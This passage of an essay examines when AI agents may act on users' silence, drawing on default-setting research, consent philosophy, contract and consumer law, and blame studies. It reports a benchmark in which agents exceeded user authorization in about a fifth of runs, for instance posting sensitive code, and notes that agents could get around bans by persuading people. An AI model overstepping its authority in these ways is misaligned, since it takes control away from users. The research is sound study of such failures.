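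An estimate can be right on average and still be too coarse. At a loss of $80, the rule is to ask all million users, which is worth $5.4 million. Suppose the assistant can identify 700,000 users of whom 99% want to cancel, leaving 300,000 of whom 69% do. The overall share who want to cancel is still 90%. If the assistant cancels for the first group unless they stop it and asks only the second group, it asks 700,000 fewer questions and the total value rises to about $7.8 million.

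### When to make everyone choose

A company could also use active choice instead of setting a default. The best evidence on when this works comes from pensions. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), Carroll, Choi and colleagues studied the employer described earlier that switched from active choice to opt-in. Until November 1997, new staff had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the pension plan. Staff hired later got a phone number to call if they wanted to join. Three months after starting, 69% of employees hired under active choice had joined, compared with 41% of those hired under opt-in.

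The company didn't penalize people for ignoring the form, and it didn't enroll those who never returned it. But its human resources staff said only about 5% failed to return it. Carroll and colleagues think this was because the form came in a packet with legally required forms, and because the department reminded people. An agent usually can't send its question along with legally required forms.

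The choices people made under the deadline don't seem to have been hasty. Their average contribution rate was about what similar employees under opt-in reached after two and a half years, and rates varied slightly less between people with the same characteristics. The comparison isn't perfect, because when the company switched between the two systems it also moved enrolment from paper to the phone and made other changes to the plan. Most of those changes made joining more attractive for the opt-in group, so the true effect of active choice may be larger than 28 points.

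Carroll and colleagues also built a model, because more people joining doesn't mean that active choice was better for them. In the model, each employee has an ideal contribution rate, which the employer can't see, and loses more the further the default is from that rate. The effort of switching varies from day to day, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet day, but present-biased employees wait too long. Active choice prevents this delay, but it requires everyone to make the effort at once, including people who would have been happy with the default.

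The people who lose most are often a moderate distance from the default. Those close to it lose little by staying, and those far from it would lose so much that they switch immediately. In the earlier example of a $50 effort, a person with b = 0.7 switches at once if the wrong default costs more than about $21 a day, and otherwise keeps putting it off. The table gives the total cost for 1,000 such people over 30 days, using made-up daily losses.

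| Daily loss under the default | Total cost of the default | Total cost of active choice |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 for everyone | $15,000 | $50,000 |
| $0.50 for half, $10 for half | $157,500 | $50,000 |
| $0.50 for half, $25 for half | $32,500 | $50,000 |

In the first row, one default suits nearly everyone. In the second, half the people put off a change they should make, and active choice is much better. In the third, the default fits half the people very badly but still beats active choice, because the poor fit makes those people switch on the first day and the other half are spared the effort of choosing.

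Carroll and colleagues prove that any of three arrangements can be best for present-biased people: a default in the middle of what people need, active choice, or a default set toward one end. If people procrastinate badly enough, active choice is always best. If they procrastinate somewhat less, it is best only when their needs differ by more than a certain amount, which grows as procrastination weakens. If they hardly procrastinate, a middle default is best when needs are similar and an off-center one when they differ widely. So a good default is not always the one that the fewest people change.

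This suggests that an agent should ask each user to choose a setting when people want different things and tend not to revisit that setting. Permission to delete old email is a good candidate. The agent should ask once, at setup, about a whole kind of action, because a compulsory choice before every deletion is just a permission prompt. It would also be sensible to ask again after a few weeks of use, as the Bing experiment did, since a new user can't yet know how good the assistant's judgment is.

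An exception applies when whoever sets the default knows more than the person choosing. Carroll and colleagues recommend active choice for how much to save but a default for how to invest the savings, because many employees know little about investments. Similarly, a subscription assistant could ask the user whether to cancel unused subscriptions, but default to a cancellation method that leaves the account restorable.

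An agent can also set different defaults for different people, which an employer seldom does. Carroll and colleagues say their results still hold in that case, but what matters is how much people who get the same default differ from one another. If an agent learned a lot about each user, and what it learned was correct, those differences would be smaller and it would have less need to make users choose.

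### What OpenAI's agents may do without asking

Developers have written some of their own rules about when an agent should ask. In 2023, before it sold agents to the public, OpenAI published a white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and colleagues. In one example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

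Shavit and colleagues suggest requiring approval for actions such as a large, irreversible payment if there is even a small chance of a mistake. This agrees with the calculation above, where a large enough L outweighs a high p. For other actions, they suggest that developers give agents common-sense assumptions, such as "users prefer if I don't spend their money". When an agent knows nothing specific about the user, it could choose the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. It should ask for clarification especially when the answer might change what it does.

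They also suggest that actions users can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those users approve in advance. An agent that has run for a long time without supervision could stop until a human reauthorizes it. A passive user's agent would then eventually halt, which is safe for most tasks but not for one like keeping a server running.

Shavit and colleagues asked but did not settle whether forming a contract should always need the user's approval, and whether users should have to spend a minimum time reviewing costly actions so that they don't approve them automatically. They also pointed out that an agent could get around a ban by persuading someone by email to do the forbidden thing.

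OpenAI's rules for Dots, from September 2026, give users more say over when an agent acts on its own. Users can choose what a dot does without asking, set preferences through Custom Rules, and pause a dot at any time. A separate check also takes place before a dot acts. Pausing helps someone who is watching, but a passive user relies on the rules and the check for protection.

The rules for payments are stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a method such as a fingerprint or Face ID. If the user does nothing, the agent doesn't make the purchase. The wallet was first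 available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

A rule that covers every purchase ignores most of what the expected-value calculation takes into account. A $4 pack of coffee filters that the user buys every month needs the same check as a $4,000 sofa. The calculation would favor buying the filters, because p is higher and L far lower for them. But the flat rule doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of p, users can remember it, and it gives some protection if someone else has taken control of the agent. A fingerprint also shows that the user was present, though not that they read the total.

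The strictness may be temporary. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time and that the goal is to give agents more control. The wallet keeps existing card protections for eligible disputes, so users can undo some purchases. Small purchases from shops with free returns would therefore be a reasonable place to start giving agents more control.

Anthropic has a different rule for programmers. In auto mode, Claude Code can delete something in the cloud without a human seeing the deletion if the checking model classifies it as something the user asked for.

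### How often agents exceed their authority

All of these rules assume that an agent stays within what the user has allowed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested this with 286 tasks. They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone further than its user allowed, and varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error, but the agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

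The researchers ran four models, each with low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). The agent could always finish the task without exceeding its authority, but nothing stopped it from exceeding it. Agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best setup to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

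Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, so the rate for ordinary errands could be much lower. But they counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they would have missed any other overstepping.

In the experiment, agents overstepped about as often on average with high reasoning effort (19.1%) as with low effort (19.3%). They also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so finishing a task was not a sign of restraint. In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). This might be because developers have worked hard on making agents resist attacks, but an agent that ignores a planted command may still tidy up files that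 nobody mentioned.

An agent following the expected-value rule should be much more careful when a mistake would do more damage. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy and 20.8% when it wouldn't. The difference could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when overstepping would cause such harm.

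Zhang and colleagues would object to using the rule for an action the user hasn't authorized. They argue that overstepping damages the user's trust and control even if it turns out well, as when an agent that was asked only for suggestions deletes a few promotional emails. L could include that damage, but an agent would have trouble estimating it. It is simpler to use the calculation only to choose among actions the user has allowed. If the user said to wait for approval, the agent should wait even if p is favorable.

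Asking the user seemed to reduce overstepping. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the type of task. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more often on tasks where the limits are easier to see. A better test would be to instruct a random half of the agents to ask.

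The simulated user in these tests also replied every time and refused every proposal that went too far. Real users would sometimes be asleep or approve without reading, and an agent that gets no answer might wait or go ahead. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people may be unavailable or influenced by how an agent words its request. They could test how much this matters by rerunning the tasks with a simulated user who answers only 60% of the time.

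## Whether silence counts as consent

Suppose a user has told an agent not to act without permission. If the agent announces a plan and gets no reply, it may go ahead only if silence counts as permission. Philosophers have debated whether it can, mostly when writing about governments and organ donation. Courts and legislators have had to decide this for sales, personal data and subscriptions.

### Simmons's conditions

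Hardly anyone has ever said aloud that they accept their government's authority, so the political philosopher A. John Simmons needed an account of silent consent in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). For Simmons, you consent when you knowingly and voluntarily give someone a right to act in a matter that would normally be yours to decide, and take on a duty not to interfere when they do. Your consent is tacit when you express it by staying silent.

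In an example from Simmons, the chairman at a board meeting announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. By saying nothing, the members agree to come on Tuesday, provided they were all awake and heard him.

Silence counts as consent only if five conditions are met. The table applies them to two users. One has an assistant that will cancel a subscription tonight unless they object. The other agreed in March to the rule "cancel anything I haven't used for ninety days" and hasn't withdrawn it.

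| Condition | Not objecting to tonight's cancellation | Not withdrawing the March rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows that the situation calls for their consent | Met if they have read the message and it explains that silence means yes | Not met, because nobody is asking |
| They have a definite, reasonable time to object and know how | Met for someone with a free minute today, but not for someone on a long flight | Not met, because no such period ever began |
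| They know when that time ends | Met by "6 p.m.", barely met by "this evening" | Not met |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Met by a working "keep" button, but not for someone locked out of the app | Met if they can find the rule in the settings |
| Objecting wouldn't have very bad consequences for them | Met, because the subscription simply renews | Met, unless withdrawing the rule disables the whole assistant |

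The last two conditions are matters of degree. The board members' silence would not count as consent if objectors had to do a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman could imprison them. But it still counts if they are only nervous about speaking to the chairman or afraid of losing a lift to the station. If an employer announces that an agent will answer routine email for all staff who don't object, this account implies that an employee who keeps quiet to avoid seeming awkward has consented, but one who keeps quiet because the last objector was fired has not.

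In the subscription example, a user who reads the message, is content with the cancellation, and deliberately doesn't reply consents to it. Inattentive and absent users don't know they're being asked, and a user who is locked out can't object, so none of them consents. The assistant can't tell these users apart. Simmons allows that the conditions don't matter if a person confirms that they meant their silence as a yes, but a user who taps "fine by me" has given express consent.

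### What a standing permission covers

The user's silence since March doesn't meet most of the conditions, but the assistant doesn't need to rely on it because the user said yes in March. It is still uncertain whether that yes covered this subscription.

People often agree to something in general while objecting to part of it. *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’* (Williams and Manson, 2022) reports that 15% of registered organ donors in the United Kingdom refuse to donate at least one of the main organs or tissues, and 10% refuse to donate their corneas. Families exclude corneas far more often. When British families agreed to a donation in 2019–2020, they excluded the corneas in 51% of cases and the kidneys in 0.25%.

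Williams and Manson argue that people need a "selective occasion", a point at which someone shows them what they can include or leave out. England's old opt-in form provided a poor one, because it listed the organs only after a person had chosen to donate "some" instead of "all". An opt-out system provides none for people who do nothing.

The ninety-day rule has the same weakness. If the assistant had listed the subscriptions the rule would catch, the user could have excluded the one with the photographs. But a subscription taken out in June couldn't have been on a list made in March. The March permission is good evidence of consent for the kinds of subscription the user had in mind, and weaker evidence for the others. The assistant could easily fix this by showing an updated list every few months.

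Companies sometimes claim a broader kind of tacit consent by stating that anyone who keeps using a service accepts its new terms. The philosopher John Locke made a similar claim about governments in the seventeenth century, when he counted lodging in a country or travelling on its highways as consent to its rule. Simmons calls it a "patent absurdity" that people could bind themselves this way without intending to. Likewise, someone who opens a banking app to check their balance has no idea they might be approving a new default action.

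### Is silence evidence or an act?

Critics of opt-out organ donation say it presumes a consent nobody gave. Williams and Manson describe four reasons why someone who hasn't opted out may not be willing to donate. The person may not know about the law, may not know how to opt out, may not have got round to it, or may have no preference.

A defender of presumed consent can answer that most people are willing, so the presumption is usually right. This treats silence as evidence of what a person wants, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the public wants. Williams and Manson imagine a country where 75% of people would donate their kidneys but only 35% would donate their corneas. Someone who stays silent there is probably willing to give a kidney and probably unwilling to give a cornea, even though they were silent about both.

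The political theorist Ben Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, agrees with the critics that nobody can presume consent, because consent is something a person does, whatever their attitude. But he argues that failing to register an objection can itself be an act of consent under the right conditions. Just as a chairperson can declare a motion carried if nobody objects, a legitimate state can decide how its citizens show consent. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh makes nearly the same argument, but adds that the person must know how the state has registered them and what that means in law.

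Treating silence as evidence of what users want can give a very different result from treating it as an act of consent. In the earlier veto-window example, 900 of the 970 silent users, or 93%, wanted the action. But if only 30% of users read their messages, 270 of those 970 chose to let the action happen, so 28% consented in Simmons's sense.

Simmons and Saunders use almost the same example of a meeting, but they seem to disagree about people who procrastinate. Someone may know the law, mean to opt out of donating, and never get round to it. On Saunders's view, this person seems to have consented if the state has declared that not opting out is consent, whatever they intended. For Simmons, they haven't, because nobody can consent unintentionally. This group is large, since so many people leave defaults alone because they put off changing them. Simmons's answer seems better, at least where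 the stakes are high, because asking for consent is meant to leave the decision with the person, and the procrastinator has decided against donating.

### Whether people know enough

In *Opt-out and consent*, MacKay (2015) argues that Saunders's defense fails and that opt-out policies don't secure people's actual consent. MacKay thinks governments may still have good reason to adopt these policies but can't claim that the policies respect people's autonomy.

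Part of the dispute is whether real countries meet the background conditions for silence to count as consent. In Wales, between 5% and 6% of eligible people opted out of organ donation in the first three years of the new system, according to *Ethical, Psychological and Social Un/certainties in the Face of Deemed Consent*. That could mean that nearly everyone else was willing, or that many hadn't heard of the change. *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation system in Wales* found that relatives poorly understood consenting by doing nothing. Only 15 of the 85 family members interviewed saw it as a positive choice to donate. The interviewees were recently bereaved and not a random sample, but the law depends on people like them accepting silence as consent.

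Saunders (2023), in *Opt‐out, mandated choice and informed consent*, replies that this is a correctable fault in how governments have introduced opt-out. Many critics prefer a law that requires everyone to make an active choice, with a public information campaign. Saunders points out that a government could run the same campaign for an opt-out system. It could send every adult information and a form to return only if they refuse. Forcing people to answer doesn't make them informed, since they can click through a cookie notice, for example, without reading it.

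Saunders argues that a government can't fairly fine people for ignoring a duty to answer that they haven't heard of, so it would have to inform the public before the fines began. This responds to the possible objection that fines would get people's attention in a way that letters don't.

This is a strong reply about information in general, but the two systems differ in how they treat people the campaign misses. Suppose the letter never reaches 5 people in 100. Under opt-out, those five become donors without consenting. Under compulsory choice, they might be fined unfairly, but the state wouldn't have their consent on file and could leave their organs alone. Saunders acknowledges that compulsory choice still needs a default for people who don't comply, and expects its supporters to prefer non-donation.

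### Defending opt-out without consent

Saunders also argued in 2010 that an opt-out system doesn't need consent, using an example from the philosopher David Estlund. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells uninjured passengers what to do to save the others. A passenger who refuses has the same duty to help as one who agrees, because refusing is wrong. Saunders reasons that most people can save lives by donating their organs after death, with little sacrifice, so they would be wrong to withhold consent. Doctors may therefore treat people who said nothing as if they had said yes. An explicit refusal still counts, even if it is made for a bad reason.

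Estlund called this idea normative consent. Manson, in *Normative Consent Is Not Consent*, objects that it is unstable. If nobody may use a person's organs without consent, then using them is still not allowed when the person was wrong to withhold it. Similarly, I may be wrong not to let a poor person have things I don't need, but that alone doesn't entitle them to take those things. The alternative rule is that doctors may use anyone's organs unless that person has refused. That rule is coherent, but it leaves almost no role for consent, because only people who had refused and then changed their minds could give it.

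Manson sees something important in the moral argument and objects mainly to calling it consent. That seems right, and it makes clear that a defender has to show that people's duty to donate is strong enough.

*Opt-Out to the Rescue* (Midtgaard and Albertsen, 2021) argues that people have a duty to donate their organs. It compares a potential donor to someone who walks past a shallow pond where a child is drowning and could save the child by getting their trousers muddy. One objection is that a donor is further removed from the person they save, and may never die in a way that allows donation. Midtgaard and Albertsen respond with a variation in which the passer-by can only pull one of several strings, one of which releases a lifesaver. They argue that the passer-by should still pull a string, even though it may not help. People for whom donation would be a heavy burden, perhaps for religious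 reasons, have no such duty, and an opt-out system lets them refuse.

Opponents object to the method as well as the goal. MacKay and Robinson (2016) argue in *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies* that taking advantage of people's biases is disrespectful because it bypasses their reasoning. In *Autonomy by Default*, Cass Sunstein adds that governments and private institutions generally need individual consent to take resources from some people to benefit others, with exceptions such as taxation. Some people resent having to do anything at all. "Don't make a decision for me," said one participant in *‘It’s like being conscripted, one volunteer is better than 10 pressed men’*, a study of people who planned to opt out. Saunders replies that compulsory choice would require the same effort, since they would have to return a form there too.

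The rescue argument gives little support to the subscription assistant, because cancelling a subscription saves the user some money but doesn't rescue anyone. An assistant that cancels without the user's agreement is acting for the user's own good, which is the kind of justification Midtgaard and Albertsen designed their argument to avoid. The argument would better suit an agent that installs an urgent security fix on a computer that criminals are using to attack a hospital.

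### A horse and an unanswered letter

An English court took a firm position on whether silence counts as consent to a contract in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John, but they had misunderstood each other about the price. The uncle wrote offering to split the difference, at £30 15s, and added: "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine." The nephew didn't reply, but he intended to sell and told Bindley, the auctioneer selling his farm stock, to leave the horse out. Bindley sold it by mistake, and the uncle sued him.

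The uncle lost because the court held that the horse had never become his. The nephew hadn't told his uncle that he accepted the offer, and the uncle had no right to make him write a letter to avoid a sale.

A presumption that the nephew was willing would have been correct, and there was still no contract. This fits Saunders's view that consent is an act. It also shows how much depends on Saunders's requirement that a legitimate authority sets the rules. Board members have accepted the chairman's authority to run their meeting, but the nephew had never agreed that his uncle could decide what his silence meant. An assistant that writes "I'll cancel tonight unless I hear from you" is in the uncle's position, unless the user has agreed to work that way. (The comparison is only an analogy, since an assistant's message to its user usually isn't an offer of a contract.)

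American law is somewhat more flexible. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law that American judges often follow, lists in section 69 the only cases in which silence accepts an offer:

- The person takes the benefit of services after a reasonable opportunity to reject them, with reason to know that the provider expected payment.
- The person making the offer has indicated that silence will do, and the person who stays silent intends to accept.
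- Earlier dealings, or something else about the situation, make it reasonable to expect the person to speak up if they don't accept.

A separate rule covers people who treat offered goods as their own.

The case that requires an intention to accept is close to Simmons's view, and it might have saved the uncle's claim, since the nephew did mean to sell. The case based on earlier dealings would apply to a restaurant that has received the same fish every Friday for years and has always phoned when it didn't want any. This second case is a useful model for agents, because a user who chose cancel-unless-stopped, and has kept some subscriptions and let others go, has a history that gives their silence a meaning. There is no such history if the user's bank switched the mode on last week.

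### Pre-ticked boxes

EU data protection law is stricter. In the 2019 *Planet49* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box allowing the company to place cookies, small files that record online activity, on the entrant's device. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because a user might not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box, and nobody could establish afterwards whether they had.

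The General Data Protection Regulation requires a clear affirmative action for consent, and its preamble excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. Even a silent user who met all five of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent wouldn't have consented under this rule. The rule excludes some genuine tacit consent, but it gives companies and courts a test they can apply.

EU law permits some opt-out uses of personal data on grounds other than consent. A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" if the person's own interests don't outweigh them, and the person then has a right to object. The law doesn't treat people who don't object as having consented. Manson likewise didn't want people who don't opt out of organ donation to be described as having consented.

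The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 applies a similar rule to shopping. A trader needs a buyer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader relied on a preset option that the buyer had to reject, such as travel insurance added to a flight, the buyer can get that money back. Under the directive, a customer who receives goods they never ordered also doesn't agree to buy them by failing to respond. The drafters had human shoppers in mind, and it is less clear what happens if a buyer's agent sees the preset insurance and leaves it in the basket.

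### Subscriptions that continue until cancelled

Subscriptions seem to break the rule in *Felthouse*, because they renew when the customer says nothing. American lawyers call this negative option billing. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as any sales term under which a seller treats silence or inaction as acceptance. The usual justification is that the customer agreed to the renewals when they signed up. That makes a subscription a kind of standing permission, and the legal disputes are mostly about how clearly the customer gave it and how easily they can withdraw it.

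The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, issued its Negative Option Rule in 1973. The 1973 rule covers only "prenotification" plans, in which a seller such as a book club announces its next item and sends it unless the member declines. It is an early law on veto windows and gives members at least ten days to reply. In 2024 the FTC extended the rule to nearly all subscriptions and required sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up, a change known as "click-to-cancel".

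The extended rule never fully took effect because the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down on July 8, 2025, days before the cancellation requirements were due to start. According to Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule Days Before Enforcement*, the FTC had found that the rule would cost businesses more than $100 million a year but had not published the preliminary analysis the law requires for such rules. The judges did not endorse deceptive subscriptions or say what silence should mean.

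Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the ruling brought back the 1973 version of the rule. The FTC restarted the process on March 11, 2026, by asking the public whether and how to change the rule, with comments due by April 13, according to Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). This step comes before the agency proposes any text, and no federal click-to-cancel rule is in force.

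Other laws fill much of the gap. National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Resuscitate Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) lists state laws on automatic renewal, the federal Telemarketing Sales Rule, and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). For online sales that continue until cancelled, ROSCA requires sellers to disclose the terms clearly, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC still uses it against individual companies (BCLP, *I’m Not Dead Yet*, 2026). New York City's own rule goes further, requiring since October 1, 2026 that customers be able to cancel a subscription as easily as they signed up (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

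### Where ethics and law agree, and where they part

Simmons and most of these laws require that people can find out what will happen if they do nothing, and that they have a fair chance to refuse without much trouble. They agree most closely on ease of refusal. Simmons's reasonably easy means of objecting is similar to ROSCA's simple way to stop charges, and New York City's rule adds a standard anyone can check by comparing the effort of cancelling with the effort of signing up. The laws are less consistent about how much time people get to refuse. The 1973 rule sets a number of days, and section 69 requires a reasonable opportunity to refuse services, but most of the other rules cover how people consent or cancel.

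Simmons and section 69 differ on what the silent person has to know. For Simmons, a person who didn't realize that anyone was asking hasn't consented, however prominent the notice was. A judge can't see what a person knew, so section 69 sometimes binds someone who merely had reason to know. EU law on data and extra charges doesn't accept silence as consent even when the person was well informed. Both the American and European approaches are practical ways of dealing with silence that nobody can interpret, but the American one can leave the risk with the customer who missed the message, while the European one puts it on the company that chose not to ask.

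The law also permits some defaults without anyone's consent, for example under the legitimate-interests rule. So even when it is legal to act on a person's silence, that doesn't show the person agreed.

The most useful step for an agent is to get the user's express agreement before relying on silence. At setup, the user could agree that for subscriptions under $20 a month, no reply by 6 p.m. the next day means "cancel", and could exclude any they want to keep. The user would then have helped decide what later silences mean, although a user who is in hospital that day still hasn't agreed to that day's cancellation. A bank that switches the mode on for all its customers has no such agreement. It can't defend a cancellation as the customer's choice, though it may be able to argue that the cancellation is cheap and easy to reverse.

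## How blame is shared between user, company and machine

If a bank sets every customer's account to make cancellations automatically unless the customer stops them, it can't claim that a customer who stayed silent agreed to a cancellation. The customer may still share the blame if the cancellation causes problems, because people can be at fault for things they never agreed to. For example, someone who ignores a smoke alarm can be partly to blame for the damage without having agreed to a fire.

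Suppose the bank's assistant tells a customer in the morning that it will cancel a photo service that evening. The customer doesn't reply, so the assistant cancels the service, and the seller erases ten years of photographs.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for a bad outcome only if the person's actions helped cause it and the person understood the situation well enough. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) call these the causal and epistemic conditions in *Don't blame me*. Not knowing is a poor excuse if the person could easily have found out.

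| Party | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| User | Could have tapped "keep" before evening, if they saw the message and could log in | Knew about the photographs, but perhaps not about the cancellation |
| Bank (deployer) | Chose cancel-unless-stopped and could have chosen to ask first | Could find out how many customers reply, but didn't know about these photographs |
| Developer | Built the mode and gave users only until evening | Could test how often the assistant misjudges, but knew little about the bank's customers |

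Neither the user, the company nor the machine had complete control or knowledge, but responsibility doesn't require that. It also isn't a fixed amount for the parties to divide. If two drivers both run a red light and collide, each can be fully to blame, even if a court divides the damages between them.

### Predictable silence

The case against whoever set the default can be put as an argument with four premises.

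1. The bank decided what would happen to customers who didn't reply, and could have decided differently.
2. It knew, or could easily have found out, that many customers wouldn't reply.
3. It knew, or could easily have found out, that some of the silent customers would want to keep their subscriptions.
4. Anyone who chooses an arrangement that they can foresee will harm some people, when a reasonable alternative would spare them, is responsible for that harm.

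If all four are true, the bank is responsible for the unwanted cancellations.

Research on defaults strongly supports the claim that many people won't reply. The bank can also predict harm without knowing which customers will suffer it. With the numbers from the earlier veto-window example, it can expect 70 unwanted cancellations per 1,000 customers.

The premise about reasonable alternatives is easier to dispute, because every setting leaves some people worse off. In the earlier example with a million users, cancelling unless the user stopped it caused 70,000 unwanted cancellations, but asking first left 360,000 people paying for something they wanted to end. If an unwanted cancellation costs $30, the bank can defend cancelling by default. It still owes the 70,000 an explanation, and probably their $30, but it may not deserve blame for the setting.

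The bank could reply that all these customers got a message and a "keep" button. This reply has some merit, because customers can still be at fault for behavior the bank predicted. A shopkeeper who leaves goods unguarded knows that some will be stolen, but the thieves are still at fault. The bank's foresight makes it more responsible, but doesn't by itself reduce the customer's responsibility.

Users are less to blame for staying passive if they lacked notice, time or skill. A customer whose notice went to a spam folder did nothing wrong. A customer who had a week to object has less of an excuse than one who had ten minutes at night. Many users would have lacked the skill to end the program that was deleting Summer Yue's email.

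Blame also depends on whether the customer had a duty to look out for the message. A customer who switched the mode on has, within reason, taken on the job of reading its announcements, but one whose bank switched it on last week has not. The second customer has done little wrong even if they saw the message and forgot about it, much as the nephew in *Felthouse v Bindley* did nothing wrong by not answering his uncle's offer to buy a horse.

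### Whether any default is neutral

Companies can also argue that somebody has to set a default. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make this point in *Nudge* (2008) with the example of a cafeteria, where the food has to go in some order and the order affects what people take. Similarly, an employer has to do something about a new employee who never returns the pension form. If no arrangement is neutral, blame should depend on how well the employer influenced people, since it couldn't avoid influencing them.

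An agent seems different from the cafeteria manager because it can usually do nothing, an option the manager doesn't have. If the assistant leaves the photo service alone, the seller's renewal terms apply, which the customer accepted when signing up.

But doing nothing can also cause harm. The unused subscription renews, and a company that advertises its assistant as a way to stop wasted spending can't disclaim all responsibility for the charge. Sometimes doing nothing isn't an option. If an agent switching a household to a new internet provider has already closed the old account, stopping leaves the family offline.

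So Thaler and Sunstein's point applies to agents, but it doesn't make acting and doing nothing equivalent. If the assistant does nothing, the customer keeps terms they once accepted, whereas cancelling replaces those terms with an outcome they may never have agreed to. That is a reason to demand better evidence before acting, especially if nobody can undo the result, but it doesn't rule out acting.

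### Harm by acting and by staying silent

Most people judge harm more harshly when somebody causes it by acting than by failing to act. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a tennis player whose opponent, Ivan, is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Ivan orders the dressing himself and John, who wants him to get sick, says nothing. Of the students, 65% rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or lets them reach the wrong conclusion, and 68% rated her silence as less immoral.

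Many of the students thought that silence did less to cause the harm. Spranca and colleagues consider this a mistake when the person's intentions and knowledge are the same in both cases and speaking up would have changed the outcome. They acknowledge that some philosophers defend the distinction.

A second experiment made the intentions more clearly equal by having Ivan order the dressing just as John is about to recommend it. Of the 35 participants who judged the intentions equal in this story or a similar version of the witness story, 12 still rated the action as worse than the silence in at least one of the two stories, and none rated the silence as worse.

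Some people will even accept a greater risk to avoid acting. Another 48 participants considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing brain damage and a treatment with a 15% chance of causing it. In 13% of the comparisons, they preferred to leave the patient untreated. When the researchers swapped the risks, participants favored the more dangerous treatment in only 2% of the comparisons. One participant explained that if the treatment went wrong, "the blame would be yours". *Omission bias*, a preregistered study with 313 participants, successfully replicated one of the 1991 experiments and also compared people who had each seen only one version.

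Acting usually changes something and doing nothing keeps it the same, but a cancel-unless-stopped default reverses this for the user. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron used scenarios in which a change happens unless somebody prevents it. People reacted more strongly to harm caused by action than by inaction, whether or not the action kept things as they were. This suggests that people will judge a silent user fairly leniently whether the default is to cancel or renew, and will judge a company more harshly for an unwanted cancellation than for an equally harmful unwanted renewal.

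A company that wants to avoid blame may therefore choose a setting that is worse for its users. In the example with a million users, the unwanted cancellations, at $30 each, cost less in total than the missed savings but would probably cause more anger. This prediction is an extrapolation, because the participants judged individuals, and John, unlike the company, wanted the harm to happen.

### Drivers who fail to correct the car

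A driver supervising an automated car is in a similar position to the user of an agent that acts unless stopped. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In some stories, a machine drives and a human is supposed to step in if it makes a mistake. In others, the roles are reversed. Participants rated the human, and either the car or its manufacturer, on 100-point scales.

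When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people put most of the blame on whichever one made it. When the main driver made a mistake and the backup failed to correct it, people blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies.

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Car could have avoided killing anyone | 16.9 |
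| 2 | 382 | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Car could have killed one person instead of five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Avoidable death, told as a newspaper article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the United States | The same articles | 2.6 |

The first three studies combine ratings of blame with ratings of who caused the death. The machine's ratings depended partly on whether its backup was a human or another machine. In the first study, a machine that drove into the pedestrian scored 68 with a machine backup but 57 with a human backup, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

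Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with carmakers. This is less alarming given that the effect in the representative sample was only 2.6 extra points, which is small compared with the machine's score of about 66. That sample read the same newspaper articles as the study that found an effect of 10.7. Most Americans may divide blame between drivers and carmakers fairly evenly.

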